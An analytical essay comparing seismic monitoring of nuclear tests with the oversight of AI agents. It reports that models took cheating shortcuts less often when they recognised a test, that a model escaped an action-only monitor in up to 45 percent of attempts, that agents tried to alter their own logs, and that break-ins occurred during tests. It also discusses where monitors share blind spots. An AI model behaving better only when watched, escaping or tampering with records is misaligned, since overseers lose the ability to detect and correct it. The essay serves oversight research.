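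A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

| Model | Took a shortcut without the line | Took a shortcut with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
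| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a developer measured a rate of 7 percent in an obvious test and the rate elsewhere was 34 percent, the developer would underestimate the problem by a factor of nearly five. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary task that had flaws in its scoring. Based on this evidence, peralice thinks the model exploits such flaws about as often as the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and has mainly become better behaved in recognisable traps.

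Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

Governments also know that the seismic network is monitoring them, and the system depends on this to deter nuclear tests. The network runs all the time, so a government cannot wait for a gap in monitoring. If AI agents were monitored the same way in tests and in ordinary use, they could not tell from the presence of a monitor whether they were being tested. Artificial tasks and odd instructions could still reveal a test.

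Simulated explosions are another partial answer, since they test the detection software but not whether a government would cheat. Planting known cases of misconduct in an AI monitor's workload likewise tests the monitor without giving the monitored model a chance to react. But it would not show how often the model misbehaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

### An agent that helps write its own record

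The comparison fails where AI agents write much of the evidence about themselves, including the reasoning text that many monitors read. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called *decoupling*, but it cannot change how a seismometer in another country responds to the waves.

The UK institute expected this evidence to become less useful. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI oversight might weaken. The institute has since measured several of the properties that oversight depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these are getting worse, some faster than they had anticipated.

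The comparison fails partly because monitoring a model's text relies on the model needing to write down its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. As models become able to work out more without writing, a monitor can learn less from their text.

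The institute also tested a monitor that read only the agents' actions. In the weakest of its simulated environments, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

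An agent might also tamper with the record. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to alter their own logs, though they described this openly in their reasoning text. METR found no evidence that the agents had falsified that text. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence, but argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that store them.

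The IDC has a similar safeguard, since at least three primary stations must record an event before it can enter the official bulletin. The closest AI equivalent would be a second record that the agent cannot change, such as a log of network traffic kept on another machine. The log would show what the agent sent and received, but not why.

### Error rates that go out of date

Earthquakes produce the same kinds of waves now as they did when the IDC's archive began, so old recordings remain useful. The newest version of NET-VISA learns from five to ten years of data. An AI company cannot rely on such a long record because it replaces its models within months. A miss rate measured on one model may be wrong for the next, as the change from under 15 to 45 percent suggests.

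Specialists in nuclear nonproliferation have a milder version of this problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) warns that software needs continual checking after it goes into use, because new data may stop resembling the data it learned from. It also warns against testing repeatedly on the same few cases, because information from the tests then leaks into the design and makes the software look better than it is. The same can happen with AI monitors if developers keep testing them on the few incidents they already know about.

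The IDC's error rates have also changed. The share of events that analysts added tripled between 2001 and 2017, which the centre knows because it kept comparing its lists. An AI company would have to measure error rates more often, repeating its test for every new model, preferably with new cases. If a monitor catches all 59 planted cases in a test, the company can be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 5 percent of cases like those.

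### Minutes instead of days

The IDC issues its first automatic event list after about an hour and its official bulletin after about ten days. This is fast enough for test monitoring because its purpose is to establish what happened after the explosion is over. An AI agent can delete data or break into a system in seconds, so a correct verdict ten days later would come too late to prevent the damage.

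AI oversight needs a fast way to stop an agent as well as fast detection. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, software flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If the later steps had taken just as long, instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. OpenAI would have saved more time by giving the reviewer or the software a way to stop the run immediately.

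The seismic system does have one fast automatic response, which is to request recordings from auxiliary stations. Its software can safely do this on weak evidence because an unnecessary request does little harm. For an AI agent, software could save extra records on weak evidence, pause the agent on stronger evidence and leave any permanent decision to a person. A pause interrupts someone's work, so the acceptable rate of false alarms is lower than for a data request.

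When even a pause would come too late, the remaining option is to limit what the agent can do. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. It then restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Nuclear test monitoring has no equivalent to the internet restrictions, because seismologists cannot limit what a government does underground.

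### Monitors with the same blind spots

Seismic stations mostly fail for separate reasons. A power cut in Norway does not affect a station in Australia. The primary stations supplied about 88 percent of their data in 2024. If each station is down 12 percent of the time and the failures are independent, three particular stations will all be down at once about 0.2 percent of the time.

AI monitors are less independent. The UK institute describes it as typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, and the two may come from the same company or even be the same model. If two monitors each miss a share *m* of serious cases and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

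m² + r × m × (1 − m).

For monitors that each miss 10 percent, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A second monitor reduces misses by 90% if its errors are independent of the first's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces misses by less than half, and at a correlation of 1 it doesn't reduce them at all.

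There is some reason to expect a monitor's errors to correlate highly with those of the model it watches. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken claim that its surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, so buying a monitor from a competitor may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Their evidence concerns models acting as agents, though, and the same models might do better as monitors.

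People can also cause failures that occur together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four break-ins it found happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same mistaken connection to the internet. These four incidents are therefore weaker evidence about the models' general behaviour than four from unrelated tests would be.

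Seismologists also face shared errors. A great earthquake can raise the noise at most stations at once, and unusual rock around an explosion can affect every station's reading of it. Anderson and Selby's screening formula therefore includes an error term that does not shrink as stations are added.

AI companies could estimate the shared error by giving two monitors the same planted cases and counting the ones both miss. They could also give the monitors different evidence, for example by having one read only the agent's reasoning and the other only its actions.

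### Work that reviewers cannot follow

An IDC analyst can usually see why the software got an event wrong. Analysts retime about half the arrivals in the official bulletin and often recognise a wave that the software has mislabelled. A person reviewing an AI agent, however, may have to judge thousands of lines of code or a long technical argument that the agent handles better than they do. Their approval is then weak evidence that the work is correct, because they could not have recognised a subtle mistake.

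An explanation from the software does not necessarily help. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues describe an image classifier that researchers applied to spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a signal over time. Experts expected vertical stripes to be the most informative parts of these pictures, and maps of which parts had influenced the classifier sometimes showed such stripes. But the original model had not recognised the signal and had classified the picture as "curtains". A reviewer who looked only at the map would have trusted the model for the wrong reason.

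Seismologists face the same limit when waveform matching finds signals too weak for an analyst to see. Kitov's version passed a test on random noise but produced false events from the Tohoku earthquake's signals. Testing a method on known cases can therefore partly replace checking each result, but only under conditions like those in the test.

Reviewers can also ask narrower questions, such as whether an agent opened a file it had no permission to read. They may still be able to answer these even if they could not have written the agent's code. Such questions do not help with sabotage inside the work itself, such as a deliberate error in a proof or an experiment. People have also not fallen behind models in every kind of judgment. In the TASTE study of research proposals, the best model agreed with the experts less often than an experienced human researcher would.

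### Who sees the records

Member states receive the IDC's raw data, so a government that distrusts the bulletin can have its own experts check the recordings. AI companies mostly keep their logs private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it would help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive. Logs can also contain customers' private conversations. These problems are much smaller for seismic recordings.

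Anthropic's alternative is to let selected outsiders in. In October 2026, it announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Two METR publications from that autumn show how much the terms can vary:

| | Review of a risk report, October | Assessment of how far AI speeds up AI research, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What METR could see | Only Anthropic's internal report | Extensive non-public information |
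| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or block publication | Any non-public information |
| What it removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed to the terms of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* before Anthropic announced the wider access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. Greater access gave METR more evidence to judge by, but readers could check less of the reasoning. In the Kara Sea dispute of 1997, by contrast, seismologists outside the US government changed minds with evidence that anyone could examine.

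Outside audits will soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch industry self-regulation.

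The first deadlines followed in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

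The auditors are meant to assess whether the companies' controls work, but the published terms do not appear to specify which logs the auditors may read, whether they can choose which sessions to review or how much they may publish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits.

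An auditor who reads no unflagged sessions could still confirm that a monitor is running and that staff answer its alerts. That would be like inspecting the IDC's stations and staffing without looking at a seismogram. Such an audit could reveal a broken control, but not an event that both the software and the analysts had missed. To look for missed cases, auditors would need records of sessions that the company's own monitor did not flag.

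Giving outsiders access can help even before they read anything. Anthropic's staff came across the fourth break-in only because they were collecting material for METR.
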